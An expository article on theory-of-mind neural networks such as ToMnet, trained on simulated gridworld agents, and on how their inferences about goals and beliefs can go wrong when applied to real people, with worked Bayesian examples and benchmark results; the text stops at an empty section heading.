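# Theory-of-mind networks trained on simulated agents and applied to real people

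## How a theory-of-mind network learns from simulated agents

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent and to predict its behaviour from them. People do this all the time. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, give the example of someone who walks to a fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. From these few movements, an onlooker will suppose that the person is hungry and was looking for food.

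A theory-of-mind network is a neural network that takes a few observations of an agent's behaviour and predicts what the agent will do, want or believe. It is also called an observer because it only watches. Researchers mostly train these networks on computer-simulated agents, such as small creatures that move about in a maze. Many of the intended uses involve people, however, such as a robot that anticipates the person beside it, or a system that infers someone's wishes from their behaviour. A person may well behave in ways that no simulated agent in the training examples did, and the network's predictions then depend a good deal on how it learned.

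### The false-belief test

The Sally-Anne test is psychologists' best-known test of theory of mind. Sally puts a toy in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the toy to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has watched this where Sally will look for the toy. Two control questions, where the toy is now and where it was in the beginning, check that a child who answers correctly about Sally followed the story and didn't just guess. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin to understand false beliefs at about three or four, and the ability becomes fully stable only at five or six.

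The test uses a false belief because, as long as Sally's belief is true, an observer, human or machine, can predict her actions correctly by tracking only the toy. The toy's location and her belief about it lead to different predictions only when she is mistaken.

### Why the agents are simulated

A network learns by comparing its predictions with the right answers. Recordings of people could supply those answers for actions, but not for beliefs and desires, because nobody has written down what the people in a set of mobility traces or activity logs believed at each moment. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, start in simulation for this reason. They argue that without such labels, no one can distinguish a model that infers mental states from one that has picked up some correlate of behaviour. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal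 Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, doubts that "true" mental-state data from people will be available in any realistic setting, and suspects that it may not exist at all. A simulator avoids this problem because the programmer sets the agent's goal and can train the agent to report its beliefs.

The other reason for using simulated agents is quantity. The best-known theory-of-mind network was trained on two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in all. According to Mao and colleagues, the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger objected that infants reach a similar level of goal inference at six months, and would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn it the same way. No one has that much human data labelled with goals. Simulated agents can take a lot of training themselves (some of those below needed over 100 million steps each), but once trained,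 an agent can run through as many mazes as the experimenter generates.

### ToMnet, step by step

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network built at DeepMind and Google Brain. Most later theory-of-mind networks of this type take it as their model. ToMnet observes agents in a gridworld, a maze of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. An agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. In most versions, it "consumes" an object by stepping on it, which ends the episode.

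1. The experimenters draw an agent from the training population, the whole set of simulated agents that supplies the examples. They let it act in several random mazes, its past episodes, and then in a new one, the current episode, which they stop at a random moment. ToMnet sees the full maze and every move. It does not see the agent's rewards, its decision rule or any label that says which agent it is.
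2. The character net, a neural network *f*, reads each past episode τ separately and turns it into a short vector. The sum of these vectors, e = f(τ₁) + f(τ₂) + … + f(τₙ), is the character embedding, ToMnet's summary of the individual agent. If there are no past episodes, e is zero.
3. The mental state net, a network *g*, reads the current episode up to the present moment together with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding, m = g(current episode so far, e). This has room for what is true of the agent only now, such as what it has already seen in this maze.
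4. The prediction net receives e, m and the present state of the maze. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode, and the squares on which the agent is likely to spend its remaining time. The technical name for the last of these is the successor representation, or expected discounted state occupancy.
5. The experimenters compare all three predictions with what the agent went on to do, and adjust the weights of the three nets together.

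The quantity that training reduces is a sum with equal weights:

L = −log π̂(a) − Σₖ log p̂(cₖ) − Σᵧ Σₛ Oᵧ(s) log Ôᵧ(s)

Here *a* is the action the agent took, and π̂(a) is the probability ToMnet gave it; cₖ records whether the agent consumed object *k*; and Oᵧ(s) is the share of its remaining time the agent spent on square *s*, with later steps counting for less according to a discount factor γ. Rabinowitz and colleagues used three discount factors, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so that ToMnet had to predict both the next few squares and the longer route. No term in the sum specifies what an embedding should contain, so the embeddings come to hold whatever information lowers the prediction error.

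This is a form of meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems so that it can solve a new one from few observations. Here, each agent is one such problem. Memorising a particular agent helps little when the next example concerns another one, so training favours the ability to infer an unfamiliar agent's characteristics. Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish a general theory of mind, stored in the trained weights, from an agent-specific one, stored in the embedding. The general one covers what agents in the training population have in common, and the agent-specific one covers how a particular agent differs. In statistical terms, the weights hold a prior and the embedding holds a posterior. Later systems keep this division. *ToMCAT* (2025), which models the teammates of a cooperating agent, has the same character net and mental net, but it averages the vectors for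 past episodes, whereas ToMnet adds them up.

### The agents ToMnet watched

Rabinowitz and colleagues use "species" for a family of agents that are built the same way and differ only in their individual parameters. Their first species has no goals. Each of its agents acts at random according to five fixed probabilities, one per action. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameter α controls how lopsided they are. At α = 0.01 nearly every agent has one action that it almost always takes, while at α = 3 most agents mix all five.

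After seeing an agent make one move, an ideal observer should give the same move a probability of (1 + α)/(1 + 5α) next time, which is about 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. With the same evidence, the right conclusion depends almost entirely on the population the agent comes from. After training on 1,000 agents of one species, ToMnet came close to this ideal for new agents of that species but did worse on agents of another. Rabinowitz and colleagues considered the first result unsurprising given existing theory on meta-learning, and presented it as a demonstration that reasoning about others begins as a problem of inference.

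The next agents had goals. Each one valued the four objects differently, usually with a strong preference for one, and received a small penalty of 0.01 for every move. It chose its route by value iteration, a procedure that computes the best action for every square of a known maze, so these agents behaved optimally given their preferences and penalties. From a single past episode, ToMnet could usually predict which object an agent would go for in a new maze. It also made sensible predictions about agents it had never watched, such as that they would leave a corner or take the only object they could reach. In one variant, a fifth of the agents were penalized 0.5 per move, and these mostly took the nearest object. After seeing an agent make a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere, but after seeing an agent take a nearby object, it was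 less certain and predicted another short trip.

The last group of agents were neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards, to reach a subgoal square and then a preferred object. There were three species. Blind agents could not see the maze and remembered only their own previous actions and rewards. Memoryless agents saw a window of 5 by 5 squares around them but had no memory. The third species had both the window and a memory. ToMnet was given no species labels, but it inferred each agent's species from past episodes. It predicted that blind agents would go straight until they hit a wall, that memoryless agents would consume any object that came into view, and that agents with both sight and memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal. It also separated the memoryless agents into two clusters that the experimenters had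 not known about, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

Removing a part of ToMnet shows how much that part contributes. The figures are average prediction errors on the deep reinforcement learning agents, so lower is better.

| Nets in use besides the prediction net | Next action, training agents | Next action, held-out agents | Object consumed, training agents | Object consumed, held-out agents |
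|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Character net | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Mental state net | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.73 means that ToMnet typically gave a probability of about 0.48 to the action the agent took, compared with 0.33 without the character and mental-state nets. The experimenters also shuffled the embeddings, so that ToMnet predicted one agent's actions using the character and mental state of another. The error on next actions for held-out agents then rose to 2.02. Using the wrong agent's embeddings was therefore worse than using none, which gave an error of 1.12.

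### False beliefs in a gridworld

Rabinowitz and colleagues changed the mazes so that agents could have false beliefs. Whenever an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a one-in-ten chance that the four objects would instantly change places. An agent could see this happen only if the objects were in its window. Otherwise, it would head back to where its preferred object had been.

In the gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, an agent sees its preferred blue object and has to walk away from it to a subgoal. When it arrives, the objects may or may not swap. ToMnet's input covers the whole maze, including every swap, but its predictions depended on where the swap happened. It predicted that the agent would be much less likely to turn back after a nearby swap, and that it would return to the old spot after a swap out of sight. A network that relied on the blue object's true position would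 have predicted a change of course in both cases. ToMnet's predictions distinguished less sharply between near and distant swaps than the agents' behavior did, and they overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained an extra output through which the agents reported where they thought each object was, and ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. The reports did not influence the agents' actions, though both came from the same memory. They say the method will not carry over to the real world as it stands, because it requires access to the agents' beliefs during training.

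Accurate predictions may not show that the network understands false belief. A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) repeated a Sally-Anne-style test with ToMnet-N, a variant of the network, and found its predictions accurate, but attributed this to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. In the 2018 work, Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a ToMnet in mazes where swaps never occurred. It produced qualitatively the same curves when swaps were introduced at test time, so it cannot have memorised the scenario. It may still have learned only which squares affect an agent's next move, and whether that counts as attributing a belief is partly a question of definition. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) cite work showing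 that standard neural networks have trouble distinguishing appearance from reality, and suspect that an observer needs some built-in structure about rational action.

### What "novel agent" meant

The main results concern agents that were not in ToMnet's training set. That set contained 120 deep reinforcement learning agents, with ten neural networks trained from different random starting points for each combination of three species and four preferred objects. The test set contained another 120 agents with the same combinations of species and preference, trained from ten new random starting points. The "novel agents" were therefore new individuals of familiar kinds, which matters for anyone who wants to apply the network to people.

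The paper's appendices suggest that the population was even narrower. The experimenters trained 33 networks for each type of agent and kept the 20 that earned the most reward, ten for training and ten for testing, so neither set included the weaker ones. They produced the four preferences by swapping the colour channels in an agent's input, which turned an agent that liked blue into one that liked pink, rather than by training separate agents. By this account, the 120 training agents came from 30 independently trained networks.

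None of this is a defect in a paper meant to show that the approach works at all, but it limits what the near-identical errors of 0.72 and 0.73 in the table can support. They are an in-population baseline, measured on new individuals from the network's own training population. They don't measure how well the network predicts an out-of-population agent, such as a person, whose way of behaving is absent or very rare in that population.

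### The alternative: writing the model down

Before ToMnet, the usual approach was inverse planning, in which the researcher writes down a model of how an agent's beliefs and desires produce its actions, then uses it to infer the beliefs and desires from the actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck, walks past it to check a parking spot behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. Most observers conclude that he wanted a third truck, the Mexican one, and had thought it might be behind the building. The model reaches the same conclusion with Bayes' rule, Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S), where A is the action, D the desires, S the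 situation, P what the agent perceives, and B₀ and B₁ his beliefs before and after he perceives it. From right to left, the factors describe what the observer expects in advance, what an agent in that situation would see, how he would revise his beliefs, and how he would then act, choosing actions with higher expected value more often. The assumption that agents are roughly rational is explicit in Pr(A | B₁, D), so anyone can inspect and dispute it. People depart from it in many documented ways, as Ho and Griffiths point out. ToMnet has no such formula, and Ho and Griffiths describe it as a way to avoid strong assumptions about rational action. But it learned from agents that planned optimally or had trained extensively for reward, so any assumptions about rationality came from the training population, where they are much harder to find.

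### Three roles for people

In experiments on machine theory of mind, people can serve as the observed agent, the judge or the partner. Success with people in one of these roles is only weak evidence of success with people in the others.

Researchers can test a model by having people watch the same agent and checking whether they draw the same conclusions. In Baker and colleagues' food truck study, sixteen participants rated the desires and beliefs of a triangle moving through 73 scenarios. The model's inferences closely matched their average ratings, with correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. However, the agent was simulated, and the analysis left out five further scenarios because no rational agent would have behaved that way. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that a model is right about a real person, because both could be mistaken.

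When the person is a partner, the system has to act on its inferences. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a ToMnet-style network in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, to estimate a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The partner need not be human. Working with a partner creates two problems that a passive observer does not face. First, a system may infer a mental state correctly but not use it, so *BASIS* (2026) does not accept correct reports about a character's mind as proof that the inference guides behaviour. Second, people adapt to the machine they are working with, as Ho and Griffiths stress, so the partner's behaviour changes while the system is learning to predict it.

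When people are the observed agents, a network's predictions are checked against what those people do, want or believe. The problem of applying networks trained on simulated agents to real people mainly concerns this role. Rabinowitz and colleagues used people in none of the three roles. They left alignment with human judgements to future work, and that would have made people the judges. Their only remark about people as observed agents was that ToMnet might one day discover structure in the behaviour of "natural or artificial populations".

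### The field since 2018

Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. Researchers have since moved on to language models, video and tests in which agents interact, and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) traces this development through the benchmarks. According to the same review, most models still update one kind of mental state at a time, for example beliefs without goals.

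In a recent critical account of machine theory of mind, Cuzzolin argues that researchers have been building partial models of something none of them had formally defined. He proposes a definition and a list of principles. One principle is that an observer should keep learning throughout its life, as children do, and he finds that work outside reinforcement learning largely ignores it. ToMnet would not meet this principle, because its weights stay fixed after training and only the embedding changes from one agent to the next. Cuzzolin's paper reports no experiments, and his claim that training only once is bound to fail rests on an analogy with child development.

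Researchers also still test these networks on new individuals of a familiar kind. The network of Doering and colleagues tracks simulated pedestrians on a map with 24 destinations, and separate parts of it estimate each walker's desires and beliefs before it predicts where the walker is going. They trained it on 15 agents. Given the whole path, it predicted the right destination 55.6% of the time for those agents and 56.9% for new ones, compared with about 4% for random guessing. Finding false beliefs was harder. On the places that an agent wrongly thought closed, the network scored 33.3% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. The new agents had newly drawn preferences, but they came from the same simulator, chose destinations by the same rule and took nearly the shortest path, like every agent in the training data. Doering and colleagues list these regularities among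 their assumptions. They regard a check against real behaviour as the main remaining step, and it would require some substitute for the missing labels.

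## What the network infers about an agent outside its training population

ToMnet returns a character embedding and predictions for any trajectory in the right format, including a person's, but it has no output to indicate that an agent is of an unfamiliar kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues expected their deep reinforcement learning agents to share some patterns of behaviour as long as their tasks, structure and learning algorithms overlapped. A person in the same maze shares the task but little of the agents' structure or learning algorithms.

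The network's inference about a person depends on how the person relates to the training population. If the person behaves like a simulated agent that was possible in training but rare, the network starts from the wrong prior (the probabilities that apply before any observation), which further observations can correct. If no simulated agent behaves like the person, further observations push the inference towards the nearest simulated agent, with growing confidence. The person's behaviour may also look like nothing in the training data, in which case the network need not behave like Bayesian inference at all.

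### People who are possible but rare

The random agents show the effect of a wrong prior most clearly, because exact inference about them takes one line of arithmetic. In the cross-species test, ToMnet did worse on agents of a species it had not trained on. Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it one past observation of each agent and scored its predictions by KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p holds the agent's true action probabilities and q the predicted ones. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and large when q gives almost no probability to something the agent often does, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. They plotted ToMnet's scores beside those of an exact Bayesian observer that starts from the training species' prior, and concluded that each ToMnet had learned an effective prior for the species it trained on.

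The cross-species test suggests that ToMnet does not generalise well to a species of agents it has never seen, although the review by Mao and colleagues says that it does. The "novel agents" in the original paper all belonged to species that ToMnet had trained on, and in their discussion Rabinowitz and colleagues claim only a general model of agents "in the training distribution". Mao and colleagues are more cautious about two of ToMnet's successors, ToMnet+ and Trait-ToM, whose predictions they describe as not transferable.

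To see how large the effect can be, suppose a person chooses one action 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time. After seeing N actions, n of them of a given type, an observer who assumes a species with parameter α gives that type a probability of (α + n)/(5α + N) next time. Before any observation, every action has a probability of 0.2 for any α. After one observation, the α = 0.01 observer gives each unseen action a probability of less than 0.01, and the α = 3 observer gives it 0.19. The table shows the expected KL divergence in nats, averaged over the actions the person might take.

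| Observer | No observations | 1 observation | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior with α = 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Prior with α = 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Equal guess for every action | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Watching the person once makes the α = 0.01 observer's predictions about four times worse than not watching. In the species it was trained on, two actions by the same agent match 96% of the time, so a single action is nearly conclusive, but this person's actions match only 40% of the time. Even after ten observations, the observer predicts worse than if it gave every action equal probability, because it gives almost no probability to any action the person has not yet taken.

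The error goes away with more observations. After 100 observations in the expected proportions (60, 10, 10, 10 and 10), the α = 0.01 observer assigns 0.600 to the favourite action and 0.100 to each of the others, while the α = 3 observer assigns 0.548 and 0.113. Both are within 0.06 of every true probability, and the α = 0.01 observer, which began badly, is now the closer of the two. The prior acts like 5α imaginary observations spread evenly over the actions. That is 15 observations for α = 3 and only 0.05 for α = 0.01, so real data soon outweigh the α = 0.01 prior.

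*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) analyses a more general case, in which a player keeps a list of possible types for its opponent and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the opponent has one fixed type, and that type is on the list with a positive prior probability, the player's predictions eventually become correct. The player may still never learn which type it faces. In one example, two types cooperate for as long as the player does. Once the player defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 per round and the other with probability 0.5. After the switch, both types behave identically, so later evidence cannot distinguish them.

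"Eventually" can also mean after a long time. The same paper ran 78 two-player games with ten methods of setting the prior, and the prior had a significant effect on long-term payoffs even though the opponent's true type was always among the candidates. One plausible reason is that a player acts on its early guesses and so changes what it sees next. ToMnet only observes, but it trained on no more than ten past observations of each agent in the experiment with random agents, and on four past episodes of each in the experiment with deep reinforcement learning agents.

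A broader training population is a more direct remedy. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained one ToMnet on the α = 0.01 and α = 3 species together and tested it with five past observations. It learned that there were two kinds of agent and specialised its inference accordingly, which they call hierarchical inference. This can work quickly. The first action gives no evidence about the species, because every first action has a probability of one in five in both. Two different actions in a row have a probability of 0.038 in the α = 0.01 species and 0.75 in the α = 3 species, so they favour the α = 3 species by about 20 to 1. The person in the example produces such a pair 60% of the time. However, every agent in this mixture has fixed action probabilities and ignores the maze, so a person who walks towards something is still outside the training population.

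### People whom no simulated agent resembles

Suppose the training population contains only agents that prefer option A and agents that prefer option B, and each picks its preferred option 90% of the time. The observer now watches a person who prefers B but goes along with the default, A, 60% of the time out of haste or habit, and picks B the rest of the time.

Each choice of A multiplies the odds that the person prefers A by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each choice of B divides them by 9. If the observer starts from even odds and sees 12 choices of A and 8 of B, it ends with odds of 9⁴, or 6561 to 1, that the person prefers A. It therefore assigns a probability above 99.9% to the wrong answer.

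The observer has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the resulting odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other, and neither describes the person. The KL divergence from the person's actual choices is 0.31 nats for "prefers A", 0.75 for "prefers B" and 0.02 for a coin toss. The observer is therefore almost certain of a hypothesis that predicts this person much worse than a coin toss would. Comparing the predicted 90% with the observed 60% would expose the misfit, but that comparison is not part of Bayes' rule.

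More observation makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. Each choice raises the log odds of that answer by 0.44 nats on average, which is the gap between the two divergences, so the odds grow by a factor of about 1.55 per choice. After 100 choices in the same proportions, the odds are 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. Over 20 choices, the person takes B more often than A about one time in eight, and the observer then reaches the right answer by luck, which happens less often with a longer record.

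This is an instance of a general theorem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, consider independent observations from a true distribution that the prior may exclude. They prove that the posterior, the updated probabilities, concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This happens because, with many observations, the likelihood is highest near that hypothesis. Most of the paper is about how fast the posterior concentrates. The theorem requires a finite smallest divergence, enough prior probability near the closest hypothesis, and a limit on how complex the set of hypotheses is. An extension covers cases where several hypotheses are equally close. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual condition on the prior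 is not enough by itself.

The finiteness condition matters for theory-of-mind networks because a hypothesis that gives zero probability to something a person does is infinitely far from that person's behaviour. The goal-directed agents in ToMnet's second experiment planned optimally, so they never stepped forward and straight back again when they could reach the object they preferred. If a hesitant person did this, as they might, every agent in the population would have a likelihood of zero, and the posterior under the exact rule would be undefined. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* gives a similar example, in which an opponent switches between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. Once the opponent has played both, the posterior is zero divided by zero.

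Another rule in the same paper adds the probabilities that a type gave to each action instead of multiplying them. This rule can handle the opponent who changes type, but it goes wrong on a simpler one. If the opponent always plays A, and the list contains "always A" and "A or B at random", adding settles on probabilities of two thirds and one third, while multiplying converges on the truth. So a rule that tolerates one departure from the assumptions may be less accurate when they hold.

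An observer can reach the right conclusion even when all of its hypotheses are wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a regression which assumes normally distributed errors can still recover the right curve when the errors have some other distribution. Similarly, in the example with the two options, if the person chose B 75% of the time with no default involved, neither simulated agent would match, but the evidence would still correctly favour "prefers B". The default causes an error because it pushes the person's choices towards one option. People's departures from the simulated agents therefore matter most when they are correlated with what the observer is trying to infer.

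Which hypothesis is closest can also depend on the situations the observer sees. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), which builds on a theorem Berk proved in 1966, studies learners whose own actions affect the data and measures closeness relative to the mix of actions they take. The mix of menus matters here in the same way. Suppose B is the default in half of the choices, and the person always takes it then. The person now picks A in only 30% of all choices, and the same observer, with the same two hypotheses, becomes confident that the person prefers B.

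Adding the missing kind of agent, one that prefers B but accepts A as the default 60% of the time, is the obvious repair, but an incomplete one. If this agent starts at odds of 1 to 1000 against "prefers A", the 12 choices of A and 8 of B favour it by about 505 to 1, which brings the odds to roughly 1 to 2. Another 20 choices in the same proportions bring them to about 250 to 1. A very small prior probability therefore only delays the right answer, while a prior of zero rules it out permanently. But an agent that picks A 60% of the time because it mildly prefers A would make the same choices. The observer could predict both agents perfectly and still be unable to distinguish them unless someone changed the default.

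ToMnet can remain uncertain about an agent's preferences when it has no evidence of them. Its blind agents cannot show which object they prefer, and in a version of ToMnet that penalised information in the character embedding, the part of the embedding that represented preference stayed at its prior for these agents. ToMnet would not stay uncertain in this way about a person who takes the default option, because a network that has only seen agents choose what they prefer will treat that person's choices as evidence of preference.

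### Behaviour unlike anything in training

So far the observer has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but a trained network only approximates the rule, using what it learned from examples. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe ToMnet's inference as amortised, meaning the network does the computationally intensive learning once, then turns observations into predictions in a single pass. Statisticians use the same approach to estimate the parameters of scientific simulators, and have studied what happens when real data differ from the simulations.

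The network q is trained on simulated data x paired with the parameters θ that produced them, by minimising the average of −log q(θ | x). *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) points out that this average runs over the simulator's data. A network can therefore reach the best possible training score and still be wrong about real data, because training never penalised its answers on those data.

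*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for amortised networks, compares them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard method that samples from the posterior afresh for each dataset. If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the assumed model, even when that model describes reality poorly. When the data differ from its training simulations, an amortised network's output can depart from that posterior and may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. In the example with the default option, MCMC would reproduce the odds of 6561 to 1, whereas a network might give a different figure.

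Schmitt and colleagues measured how a network's estimates drift on unfamiliar data, using a problem whose exact answer they knew. They trained a network to estimate the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 observations, with true means drawn from a standard normal prior. On data from the same source, its estimates were accurate and its uncertainty well calibrated. They then gradually altered the test data by changing the prior or the spread of the observations, or by replacing some observations with noise. In general, the further the test data were from the training data, the further the network's estimates were from the exact ones.

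A wrong prior alone was enough to cause errors, which matters for people who are possible but rare under the prior. With 100 observations, the standard normal prior pulls the exact estimate towards zero by only about 1%. The network's error was larger because it had seen few or no examples in the region where the new means lay. So a network that has learned the formula only on typical agents may not make the corrections in the earlier table, even though the formula itself does.

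Schmitt and colleagues also tested the size of the network's summary, comparing a network that compressed each dataset into two numbers, the minimum for this task, with one that used four. Changes in the spread and noise of the data barely affected the first network's estimates but clearly affected the second's. ToMnet's character embeddings had two numbers in the simplest experiments and eight in the harder ones. Whether larger embeddings make ToMnet more fragile is an open question, since a person's trajectory differs from a simulated one in more than noise.

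Another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues comes closer to human behaviour. It uses the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how long people take over simple two-way decisions. In the model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. The network had to infer five parameters from a set of reaction times, including the speed at which evidence builds up and the height of the threshold. The researchers then replaced 10% of the reaction times with very fast guesses, very slow responses of the sort that mind-wandering causes, or both. On clean data, the network and MCMC gave nearly the same posterior. In the example shown with unmodelled slow responses, their posteriors differed considerably.

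MCMC and the network used the same wrong model in this experiment, so the disagreement between them reflects the network's own error, not the model's. It doesn't show which of them was nearer to the truth. All the reaction times were simulated, so the experiment shows how a network reacts to lapses that people are known to have, but not how often real participants would cause the problem. Schmitt and colleagues call this kind of network error silent because the resulting posterior can look legitimate.

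O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) also note, in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, that such inference can degrade significantly when the simulator is wrong. Their method learns an explicit model of the gap between simulation and reality from several unlabelled real observations. It outperformed earlier methods on a number of misspecified benchmarks. For a theory-of-mind network, the equivalent data would be recordings of people without labels for their goals, which are much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

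All of these networks estimate the parameters of a simulator, whereas ToMnet predicts actions. The comparison rests on their training, since both kinds reduce a log-probability error on simulated examples alone. ToMnet's cross-species test does not settle whether it has the same weakness. The agents in that test were new in their overall statistics, but no input was unfamiliar to any of the networks tested, because each input was one action in one maze and every species of random agent includes agents that favour each of the five actions.

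Longer observation could change that, because the longer the network observes this person, the less the record resembles its training data. In the earlier population, where half the agents prefer A and half prefer B, about one in 5,600 records of 20 choices contains 12 choices of A and 8 of B. A network trained on 32 million such records would have several thousand examples of this pattern and could learn the Bayesian answer to it. A record of 100 choices with 60 of A and 40 of B has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, so it would almost certainly never appear in training. The network might still extrapolate correctly, since the exact rule only counts choices, but its training doesn't guarantee that.

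## Tests on unfamiliar simulated agents and scenes

The worked examples with random agents and default options show how an observer could misjudge a person, but they don't measure how much accuracy a trained network loses on unfamiliar agents or scenes. Researchers have measured this in simulation by leaving some kinds of agent or scene out of the training data and then testing the network on them.

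Several of these tests use a method from infant research called violation of expectation. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists show an infant an agent that behaves consistently, then either a plausible or an implausible next event, and compare looking times. The tests measure a network's prediction error instead of looking time. The network passes an item if its error is larger on the implausible video, so guessing gives a score of 50%.

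### New obstacles, same kind of agent

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, assembled 3,360 trials from 9,240 short 3D animations in which a sphere, cone or cube walks, jumps or climbs towards an object. They used 1,920 trials for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing, and only the test trials include surprising endings. Each trial shows how an agent typically behaves and then tests one of four expectations:

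- Goal preferences: the agent should go to the object it chose before, even if that object has moved.
- Action efficiency: the agent should stop jumping once there is nothing to jump over.
- Unobserved constraints: if the agent jumps behind a screen, the screen should fall to reveal an obstacle that explains the jump.
- Cost-reward trade-offs: the agent should choose the object for which it earlier overcame the harder obstacle.

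Every scenario has two to five types of trial, with different layouts that rule out simple cues.

Shu and colleagues compared two observer models, ToMnet-G and BIPaCK. ToMnet-G is ToMnet with a graph neural network at its input, which represents each object and obstacle separately. BIPaCK is an inverse-planning model that rebuilds the scene in a physics engine. It assumes that the agent weighs an object's reward against the effort of reaching it, and infers both quantities from the agent's earlier behaviour. It then measures how far the agent's path departs from the one BIPaCK would have planned.

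For comparison, 300 people rated 240 of the test trials for surprise on a scale from 0 to 100, with ten people per trial. Their average ratings put every pair of videos in the right order, and a single person's ratings did so for 91% of pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order.

| Observer and training | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
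|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 95 | 91 | 92 | 87 | 91 |
| ToMnet-G, trained on everything | 84 | 94 | 85 | 82 | 86 |
| ToMnet-G, tested on a held-out type | 81 | 63 | 70 | 35 | 63 |
| ToMnet-G, tested on a held-out scenario | 73 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| BIPaCK, trained on everything | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| BIPaCK, tested on a held-out type | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| BIPaCK, tested on a held-out scenario | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

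Even on familiar trials, where ToMnet-G scored 86%, it relied partly on a shortcut. In the goal-preference trials where the less preferred object was also harder to reach, the network ranked every pair correctly. When both objects took equal effort to reach, only the agent's earlier choices could show which one it preferred, and the network scored 73% on one type of trial and 53% on the other. Shu and colleagues attribute uneven results like these mostly to overfitting. In some trial types the agent always avoided the harder obstacle, and the network relied on that cue instead of the agent's history.

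Oddly, ToMnet-G did worse on held-out types of trial than on whole held-out scenarios, probably because its training was less varied. For the held-out types, Shu and colleagues trained a separate network on the remaining types of one scenario, which for cost-reward trade-offs left a single type. In one type of action-efficiency trial, the surprising video shows the agent passing straight through a wall. ToMnet-G gave that video the higher surprise rating in only 5% of pairs after training on the other action-efficiency types, but in all pairs after training on the other three scenarios.

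BIPaCK lost about two points in each test. It did worst on trials where the agent should jump over a low wall. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around the wall, because it had misjudged from the training trials how much effort jumping takes. The main results for both observers use exact positions from the simulator, which a camera would not provide directly. BIPaCK also needs a built-in model of physics, which Shu and colleagues acknowledge may not be available for real scenes.

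In AGENT, only the scene changes between training and test. Every agent has a preferred object and heads for it along a path scripted by the programmers, so ToMnet-G lost 12 to 23 points without any change in how agents make decisions. A person in an unfamiliar room would differ from the training data in both the scene and the way they make decisions. The human ratings don't test this case, because the 300 participants judged the agents and were not observed themselves.

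### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

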